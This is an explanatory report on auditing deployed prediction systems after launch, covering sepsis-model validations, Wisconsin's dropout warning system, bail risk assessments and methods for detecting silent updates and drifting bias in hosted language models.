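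In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction model covering 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. They excluded units where the model's alerts were already live, because the alerts might have changed how staff treated patients. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

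Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and of little clinical use.

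In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's reply that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and without the tuning that hospitals should do first. The point about the threshold is weak, because a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and would not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Epic also noted that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is about one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged. The point about tuning looks better in hindsight, because the second version of Epic's model, which hospitals train on their own data, has performed much better.

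#### Scores made after doctors suspected sepsis

A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), examined when the model made its accurate predictions, using 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. It took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off and moved the cut-off progressively earlier. The AUC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 with only scores from before clinicians had ordered any relevant test or treatment.

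The likely reason is that the model's inputs included signs of what doctors already believed. Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor, for example, so prescribing them for suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. A high score that comes after the order may be correct, but it is of little use to the doctor.

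The method probably exaggerates the contrast. Patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others, and the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, which would inflate the 0.87. With the earliest cut-off, patients with sepsis often contributed only a few hours of scores, so the imbalance is likely to reverse, which would depress the 0.47. Still, a fall from 0.87 to 0.62 or below is large enough that an auditor should always check which scores a published AUC includes.

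According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure comes from Kamran and colleagues' strictest cut-off. The highest matches the result of a 2023 study that, as Dutta and colleagues note, identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. A plot of these results by year of publication would show large swings in accuracy that came at least partly from the researchers' methods.

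### Which version did the hospitals run?

The broadest evidence on Epic's tools comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York. They combined 22 studies covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients, and could pool results for five tools.

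| Tool predicts | Studies | Patients or encounters | Pooled AUC | Epic's own AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 7 | 542,983 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 3 | 922,754 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 145,595 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death (End-of-Life Care Index) | 3 | 217,885 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 93,863 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

These averages hide wide differences between hospitals. In one study of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. If a hospital group acquires a cancer centre, the model's overall accuracy could therefore fall without any drift at the group's existing sites.

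The review's tables describe each study's institution, patients, outcome rate and AUC, but they omit the model's version and the years in which the hospitals treated the patients, which is a more serious gap for a retrospective audit. Patel and colleagues knew of only one published validation of a second-version model, which suggests that the 22 studies mostly tested first versions. Epic made the same point in its response, reported in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The review is therefore good evidence that the older tools fell short of Epic's figures, but it can't show whether any of them declined over time. It also couldn't compare calibration, because most of the studies hadn't reported it.

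A stronger design runs both versions on the same patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this at four US health systems, with 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. Across the health systems, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Because the patients, period and definition of sepsis were the same, changes in any of these can't explain the difference. The new version also depended less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the study counted only scores from before clinicians ordered tests or antibiotics.

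These figures exclude some hard cases. The new version is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. False alarms also remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so an auditor needs to know which local copy of version 2 a hospital ran and what threshold it used.

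Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations were using version 2 in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using version 1.

### Finding the cause of a decline

An auditor who separates the results by year and version may still be unable to explain a fall in accuracy, because changes in the patients, the model, the outcome labels and staff behaviour can all produce similar figures.

Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in alerts from Epic's model at the start of the pandemic, even though hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling elective surgery. The remaining patients were probably sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but a count of alerts can't show how many were. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no such surge at their two German hospitals.

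Stored inputs and a dated list of versions help separate changes in the patients from changes in the model. Running an old version alongside the new one, as Wong and colleagues did, is better still, but a hospital has to arrange this in advance or keep a working copy of the old version to run later.

The effect of the staff's response is harder to isolate. If doctors treat a flagged patient in time and prevent the predicted event, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) address this with causal inference methods, which try to account for treatments that clinicians gave because of a prediction. The staff's response can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them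 to order both, so the model may help create the label that confirms its prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, which suggests that the effect was small.

In 2021 the Michigan team solved this by leaving out units with live alerts, but that works only while some units don't have them. Once a hospital has alerts in every unit, an auditor needs records of who saw each alert and what they did next, and those records may well be missing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out that TRIPOD+AI, a standard guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, does not require researchers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments might affect a model's performance. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial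 Intelligence Models* cites research finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

A tool can also help patients even if it is less accurate than advertised. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments where a vendor's model performed worse than the vendor had reported. After the departments introduced it, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Deaths among them fell from 6% to 4%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The departments also recorded sepsis in 0.34% of visits, up from 0.28%, so staff may have begun to recognise milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the model saved no lives.

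## Estimating what would have happened without the system

To find out whether a system helped, an auditor needs outcomes for similar people whom it did not affect. Once an organisation uses the system for everyone, there are no such people. If a benefits office uses the system to score every claim in the country, the auditor can compare this year's claimants with those from before the launch, but the rules and the economy have changed since then. Switching the system off for a month would not restore the old conditions either, because caseworkers who have seen scores for years may have forgotten how they used to choose claims or learned from the scores.

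### Predictions that change the outcome

Timely treatment can make a correct sepsis warning look like a false alarm, but a prediction can also help cause the event it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a lender that charges a risky applicant more interest, which may cause the predicted default. If it does, the lender's model looks more accurate than it was.

Suppose a city council's model estimates that each of 1,000 tenants has a 40% risk of eviction. The council sends an adviser to all of them, and 200 are evicted. At least two explanations could account for the difference between the 400 evictions expected and the 200 that happened.

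| | Good model, useful advice | Decayed model, useless advice |
|---|---|---|
| Evictions predicted | 400 | 400 |
| Evictions without the advice | 400 | 200 |
| Evictions prevented | 200 | 0 |
| Evictions observed | 200 | 200 |

Suppose a model predicts that 40% of tenants with a certain score will be evicted, the council gives them advice, and 20% are evicted. The council may have halved the number of evictions or wasted its money, and its records would be identical in either case. Data on a million more tenants who got advice would not help, because the auditor needs to know what happened to tenants with the same score who got none. If 40% of them were evicted, the model was right and the advice worked, but if only 20% were, the model was wrong and the advice did nothing.

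A wrong guess can do harm. An engineer who sees twice as many predicted evictions as real ones might recalibrate the model by halving its scores. If the advice was working, many tenants would fall below the cut-off for a visit, and their risk would go back up to 40%. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) cites research showing that evaluations based on observed outcomes underestimate the risk of the high-risk people who would benefit most from help.

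### Outcomes that nobody observed

With selective labels, some outcomes are missing altogether. The benefits office learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. In a criminal court, by contrast, the lenient decision produces the information. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail until the trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime.

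Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims, investigates 2,000 and finds errors in 500. The records are consistent with an overall error rate anywhere from 5% (500 claims), if all the uninvestigated claims are correct, to 85% (8,500 claims), if they are all wrong. Auditors can't assume that the uninvestigated claims have the same 25% error rate as the investigated ones, because the office picked the claims that looked suspicious.

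Suppose the office also checks 400 of the 8,000 remaining claims at random and finds 20 errors, or 5%. That suggests about 400 errors among the 8,000, for a total of about 900 and an overall rate of 9%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the 95% interval runs from about 7.6% to 11.1%, a range of less than four percentage points, compared with 80 before the extra checks.

A lender can face both problems at once, because it sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts, and its decisions may also change how people behave. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) covers this combination.

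### Comparisons that arise by accident

If nobody set aside a random sample, an auditor can look for a natural experiment, in which similar people were treated differently for reasons unrelated to their likely outcomes. Each kind of natural experiment depends on an assumption that the data can support but not prove.

| Source of the difference | Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | People just above and just below it | Nothing else that matters changes at the threshold |
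| Staggered roll-out | Changes over time in offices with and without the system | Without the system, outcomes would have changed by the same amount in both |
| Lenient and strict decision-makers | Similar cases that went to each | Chance decided who got which case, and decision-makers affect outcomes only through the decision |
| Outage | Cases during the outage and just before or after it | The cause of the outage did not affect outcomes, and staff decided as they would have without the system |

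The threshold method is called regression discontinuity. When a system launches suddenly, the launch date can serve as the threshold. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared people booked into jail just before and just after a court system adopted a risk score. They found that the score increased releases without a cash payment and reduced detention.

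Suppose a benefits office staggers its roll-out, introducing the system in the north first. Before the south gets the system, overpayments fall from 10% to 7% of claims in the north and from 12% to 10% in the south. The estimated effect is a fall of one percentage point, because the north's rate would probably have fallen by two points anyway. The auditor can check whether the two regions' rates rose and fell together in earlier years. If managers started in the north because it had just had an unusually bad year, its rate would probably have fallen further than the south's even without the system.

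Auditors can estimate some missing outcomes by comparing decision-makers who differ in strictness. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 miss their court date, and the lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the extra 300 defendants account for 90 missed dates, a rate of 30%. The outcomes for the 100 defendants the lenient judge detains are unknown, so the rate if the court had released everyone could be anywhere from 15% to 25%.

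*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the assumptions needed to get an exact answer from this kind of comparison overly strong. Reporting a range like the one above is often more honest.

Whatever stops a system often affects people in other ways too, which makes even a sudden outage hard to use as a comparison. Wisconsin's education department produced no preliminary dropout scores for the 2020–21 school year, because schools had closed in March 2020 and pupils had not taken the exams used to calculate the scores. The pandemic also disrupted the pupils' education, so an auditor can't attribute a change in their graduation rate to the missing scores. The faulty scores in Allegheny County were closer to a usable natural experiment, because they changed what call workers saw while the families' histories stayed the same.

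### The Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. DEWS used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student, such as test scores, attendance, suspensions, race and family income, to estimate the student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It then labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. High-school counsellors were the main users. The state recommended that they look first at new students labelled high risk, but it did not prescribe any particular help.

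Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) obtained the scores and graduation records of about 215,000 students for *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80. The scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, but students with higher scores graduated more often.

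To find out whether the labels helped students, the researchers compared those just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label. DEWS gave a student this label if their score plus a margin of error was below 78.5. The margin was about 3 points for most students, so the cutoff between moderate and high risk was a score of about 75.5. Students with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 have almost the same prospects, but only the first got the high-risk label. If the label led to useful help, graduation rates should be higher just below the cutoff than just above it.

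Among 1,888 students within one point of the high-risk cutoff, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 11.6). At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimated gain was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A gain of 5 points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the results are compatible with no effect or a small harm.

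The comparison passed the usual checks. Students were not bunched on one side of the line, as they might have been if someone had adjusted scores, and those on either side had similar attendance and backgrounds. The size of the effect is less certain. The estimate rose to 5.7 points when the researchers halved the range of scores around the line and fell to 2.4 when they doubled it, and both intervals included zero.

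Several problems would tend to push the estimate towards zero and may have hidden part of any effect. The researchers limited this analysis to districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, but the login records from before 2018 no longer exist. All the students in the study had started high school by then, so some of these districts may have ignored the scores in the earlier years, when they mattered. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, schools received preliminary scores at the start of the year, which the department later replaced with final ones, keeping only those. The department reports that this changed the risk category of very few students, but students close to the threshold are the most likely to have switched. Schools could also set their own threshold.

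The threshold design also can't show how DEWS affected students far from the threshold, or how Wisconsin would have fared without it. Perdomo and colleagues therefore tested, across all students, whether adding the DEWS scores and labels to everything else known about a student improved predictions of who graduated, as it should if the labels had changed anyone's prospects. The predictions barely improved. However, the test works only if similar students got different scores by chance, and the state's yearly retraining of the model may have produced too little of this variation.

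Randomised trials of similar systems have not found large benefits either. Perdomo and colleagues cite one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. Chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change.

#### Choosing students by their school

The researchers also asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, then tested both on about 40,000 other students. DEWS labeled about 11% of students high-risk, so they looked at the 11% that each model rated most at risk. Of the students chosen with individual data, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those chosen with school and district data.

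Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters. If help raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to either group of 4,400 students produces about 220 more graduates. School-level data are also cheaper to collect and easier to explain, and using them directs money to the schools where dropouts are concentrated (five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts).

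The conclusion depends on help adding the same number of points for everyone. Suppose instead that one in eight students who would otherwise not graduate on time do so with help. The group chosen with individual data contains about 1,716 such students and the group chosen by school about 1,408, so the gains would be about 215 and 176 graduates. The researchers reasonably reply that the students chosen by school had better attendance and test scores and might respond better to help. The data don't settle this, because nobody recorded what help each student received. School-level targeting would also overlook struggling students at strong schools. The researchers caution against applying the result to places with very different geography, such as New York City.

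#### Two descriptions of the same accuracy

The Markup, an American news outlet that covers technology, investigated DEWS in April 2023 and was much more critical of its accuracy. Its *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reports that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time.

The Markup's finding is compatible with the academic study, in which almost 70% of students with a high-risk label graduated. The Markup treated the label as a prediction that the student would fail to graduate. But a student could get the label with a predicted 75% chance of graduating, and if the scores are accurate, about 75 of every 100 such students will graduate. Perdomo and colleagues instead asked whether DEWS ranked students in the right order, which matters more to a counsellor deciding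 whom to see first. About 30% of the high-risk group failed to graduate on time, three times the state average. The Markup's measure matters more to a student told they are "high risk", and some students told its reporters that the label was stigmatising.

The two analyses also differ on race. The Markup found that DEWS was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students, while Perdomo and colleagues found its scores more accurate for non-White students. Both findings can be true if they measure error differently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 White students are labelled high risk and 70 of them graduate, while 400 of 1,000 Black students are labelled high risk and 240 of them graduate. The high-risk label is then right more often for Black students (40% against 30%). But if 940 of the White students and 750 of the Black students graduate in total, the label was wrong for 32% of the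 Black graduates and 7% of the White graduates.

The academic study also found a disadvantage for non-White students in the opposite direction. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of around 35 and non-White students around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach the White students first.

The Markup's summary overstated the evidence by saying that DEWS had had no effect on graduation among students labelled high risk. The study could not distinguish zero effect from a fairly large one. A later Markup article, García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, correctly reports that the researchers couldn't rule out zero. The department told The Markup that it had a "fundamental misunderstanding of how this system works", but did not explain what The Markup had misunderstood.

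The Markup's interviews help explain why the effect may have been small. One superintendent said of the department, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Of the 80 districts that answered its survey, which may not be typical, 38% used the predictions. The login records suggest that about two-thirds of districts looked at the predictions, but some of those districts may not have acted on them.

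The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 while it considered other tools. The withdrawal is unlikely to allow a better comparison because it affected every district on the same day. Students who were in eighth grade at the time are not due to graduate until 2028.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a simple threshold comparison would have given the wrong answer. Judges there have long received a risk assessment when deciding whether a defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. From March 2011, defendants with 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges saw the category but not the points. In June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

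*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) estimates the effect of the recommendation by comparing defendants with 13 and 14 points. After the law took effect in June 2011, only one of these groups had a recommendation, but judges also saw different labels for them, "moderate" and "high". The labels had differed before the law too, so Albright compared the gap between the groups before and after it. Suppose judges waived money bail for 25% of defendants with 13 points and 20% of those with 14 before the law, and for 35% and 20% after it. The gap would have grown from 5 percentage points to 15, so the law would account for 10 of them.

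The real increase was around 40% for defendants just below the threshold. But the law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the category changes but the recommendation doesn't. She concluded that they had used the categories in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone had increased lenient decisions by between 30% and 40%. She suggests that the recommendation gave judges some protection, because whoever had written it would share the blame for a bad outcome. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that judges might want this protection because a mistake becomes visible only if they release someone.

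An auditor who measured the effect soon after the launch would have overstated the long-term result. The Intercept (2020) describes an earlier study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, in which the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, as judges returned to their old habits.

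A system may change decisions without bringing any benefit. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing practice when they received risk assessments, but public safety did not detectably improve and imprisonment did not fall.

### What a randomised trial adds

An organisation that plans ahead can randomly choose which cases get a prediction. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a crime or committing a violent crime. The scores feed into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge saw the assessment in about half of them.

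Randomising makes the two groups comparable enough that the number who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond cancels out, even though it doesn't reveal how defendants who received cash bail would have behaved with one. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants and this unknown number, N, is the same in both.

| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then trouble (wrongly lenient) | 150 | 145 |
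| Signature bond, no trouble | 600 | 615 |
| Cash bail, but would have caused no trouble (wrongly harsh) | N − 600 | N − 615 |

Whatever N is, the assessment has prevented 5 wrongly lenient decisions and 15 wrongly harsh ones, lowering the error rate by 2 percentage points. This calculation is valid only if the assessment affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It would fail if judges told defendants their scores and defendants changed their behavior as a result.

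In the real trial, judges agreed with the assessment's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, but their error rate did not improve significantly.

The researchers could also estimate how the tool would have performed with no judge involved, although no defendant's bail had been decided that way. When the judge and the tool both chose cash bail, they were either both right or both wrong, so the researchers could compare them without knowing the outcome. The outcomes they needed were missing only where the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, which happened in fewer than 10% of cases. Even with the most favourable assumptions about those cases, the tool alone would have set cash bail for more people who didn't need it.

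Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) reached a less favorable conclusion about judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Using a natural experiment, they found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when overriding it. The studies cover different settings and define good decisions differently, so an auditor shouldn't assume that either result holds in another court.

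Advance planning can also improve the records. *Triage Score* (2026) describes another trial of the same assessment in Utah, where judges made initial bail decisions from written files in an online system. The researchers obtained the police affidavits and other materials the judges had seen, which few retrospective auditors can do.

Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the design of a trial can change how judges respond to a tool and so distort the estimate of its effect. For instance, a judge who sees scores in half of all cases may apply what they have learned to the other half, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

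### When the model has changed since the trial

A trial measures the effect of the version that was running at the time, and organisations can rarely run a new trial for every update. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) show how to use an old trial to estimate upper and lower bounds on the effect of a new version. They run the new version on data from the trial's patients and see where its predictions differ from the old version's.

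Suppose 876 of the 1,000 patients in a trial of a diagnostic model recovered. For simplicity, assume that doctors trust both versions equally and that outcomes are the same when the predictions are the same.

| Patients | Number | Recovered with old version | Possible recoveries with new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions agree | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Only the new version is right | 60 | 30 | 30 to 60 |
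| Only the old version is right | 40 | 36 | 0 to 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 876 | 840 to 906 |

Without further assumptions, any number of the 100 patients in the middle rows might recover, so the total could be between 810 and 910. Zhang and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. In this example the new version is more accurate, but the trial still can't show whether it would save more patients.

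Their full method allows for doctors following a better-performing model more readily, and assumes that this helps patients when the model is right and harms them when it is wrong. Data from a trial of two models can refute these assumptions. For example, if patients did better with the model that was wrong about them, correct predictions must sometimes do harm. Passing such a test doesn't prove the assumptions, particularly for a version that nobody has tried.

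The method works best when someone can eventually establish the correct answer for every case and the prediction doesn't affect that answer. A hospital may be able to establish correct diagnoses by reviewing old scans. This is much harder in a bail court, where the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

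## Detecting silent updates to hosted language models

An auditor must know that a system has a new version before using an old trial to estimate that version's effect. Customers of a hosted language model may never learn of a new version, because they only exchange text with the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. If the benefits office used such a model to answer claimants' questions, it could keep every question and answer for years and still not know which version wrote each answer.

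### What can change behind a model's name

A hosted service includes several parts besides the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The provider can change any of them without changing the name that customers use.

| Part of the service | Example of a change | Possible effect on the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | More training, or storing the numbers less precisely to save money (quantization) | Different answers to almost any question |
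| System prompt (hidden instructions added to each request) | A new instruction to avoid legal advice | Claimants get fewer answers about appeals |
| Filters | A stricter check for references to self-harm | The service refuses some distressed claimants |
| Routing | Sending simple-looking questions to a cheaper model | Quality varies from question to question |
| Retrieval | A new way of searching for documents | The model relies on a different page of the rules |

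*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that current rules on AI focus mainly on a model's weights, although many changes happen elsewhere. For example, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. Filters can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have, so two customers using the same model can get different refusals.

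Some model names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to different snapshots over time. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. If an office had logged only the alias, its records would appear to show one model throughout.

A version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee a fixed version. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but a customer who read only the model's answers would not have known.

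Even if a model snapshot never changes, other parts of the service can. Facchini examined the documentation of five model providers and one hosting company, and found that four of the six offered names for fixed versions. Only Anthropic promised without restrictions that the model behind such a name would stay the same, but its promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model.

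### A funding audit repeated after a year

Facchini tested how long a fairness audit of a hosted model stays accurate by running the same audit three times over 13 months. Each model received a start-up pitch and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and, if so, how many euros.

In the first two rounds, every model saw the same pitch for an AI language-learning tool. The founder had one of 36 names, which signalled gender and origin, and a degree from one of six universities, three classed as elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three as non-elite (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, or 5,400 calls per model. The first round, in September 2025, tested four models, and the second, in September 2026, tested six. A third round, in October 2026, tested six models on the original pitch and five new pitches.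 The three rounds totalled 248,400 calls.

All the models favoured founders from elite universities. This preference appeared in all 16 runs with the original pitch, and in the last round it was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. Facchini suggests that the models share it because they learned from similar data about past investors. The audit doesn't treat the preference as necessarily unfair, because a fund might have an economic reason for it.

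#### What happened to the four original models

The preference lasted longer than most of the models in which Facchini had first measured it.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice period in the documentation | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Still available, with shutdown due on 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google's gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | None for stable models | About 3.5 months |
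| Mistral's mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Together AI withdrew it from its shared service on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is documented |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Anthropic, whose models joined the audit in 2026, documents a 60-day notice period. The stated periods for generally available models therefore range from zero to six months, and the providers can edit the documents that contain them. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

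These periods are short compared with how long people rely on an audit. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, which is valid for up to a year. A provider could give its full promised notice and retire the model while that audit was still valid.

#### The model that kept its name

Only the OpenAI snapshot was still available under its original name after a year. In September 2025, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later, with character-for-character identical prompts, the difference was €12,966. Measured in standard deviations of the amounts, the difference fell by about a fifth, from 0.47 to 0.37.

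Other effects changed more. The advantage of 0.30 standard deviations that founders with French names had over White American founders disappeared. The penalty for attending a university in China rather than the United States shrank by 60%, and the penalty for a British one by 79%.

Facchini tested nine effects together to see whether chance could explain the differences, and found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). The evidence that the elite premium itself shrank is weaker. The fall is statistically significant if each of the thousands of calls counts as a separate observation, but not if each of the 36 names does. The second test is stricter because answers about the same name tend to be similar, so 150 answers about one founder provide less information than one answer about each of 150 founders.

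Facchini repeated the test after five weeks and measured a premium of 0.38, almost the same as in September 2026, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the change over the year. But one repeat isn't enough to establish how much variation is normal. Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 went from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, a larger shift than the OpenAI model's in a year, although the API reported the same model both times.

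The cause is also unknown. The 2025 responses were saved without the model name that the API returned, and OpenAI's usage records no longer go back that far. The collection code is therefore the only evidence of which model Facchini requested in that round. If the code is right, OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model or replaced the model behind the name, and the outputs can't show which.

#### Successors with the same preference in a different form

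When a provider retires a model, an audit of the old one may not apply to its successor. In Facchini's audit, the pattern of effects differed between the old and new models for all four providers. Only the two OpenAI models were tested on the same day, so for the other three providers, changes to the service over the year between tests may also have contributed to the differences.

DeepSeek's models differed most. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and it gave the elite founders it funded €30,435 more. With the new model, the gap in funding rates was 33 points, but the gap in amounts among funded founders was €9,403. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

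### How outsiders test for a change

#### Repeating the same prompts

The simplest way to look for a change is to send the same prompts on two dates and compare a statistic such as the refusal rate. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the statistic will differ somewhat even if the model hasn't changed.

Suppose the benefits office's model refuses 10% of claimants' questions in January and 13% in June. A standard formula gives the number of responses needed at each date to detect such a change:

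n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. Detecting a change half as large with the same power would take almost four times as many responses. With only 300 responses at each date, the test would detect the original change about one time in five. An auditor who ran the test every day at the 5% level would get about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed.

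The formula is valid only if the responses are independent. Sending 20 questions 89 times each would produce enough responses, but they would show only how the model answers those 20 questions. A new filter that blocks questions about eviction might not affect any of them.

A well-known 2023 study used repeated prompts to compare that year's March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Facchini, it found large differences in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and computer code. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that the versions were openly different. The study is therefore good evidence that successive versions can behave differently, but not that a provider secretly changed a snapshot.

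Critics of the 2023 study replied that changed behaviour need not mean lost capability. If a model starts adding formatting marks around its code, for example, a test that runs the raw output will fail even though the code is as good as before. An auditor therefore needs to keep the full responses as well as the scores.

#### Comparing whole responses

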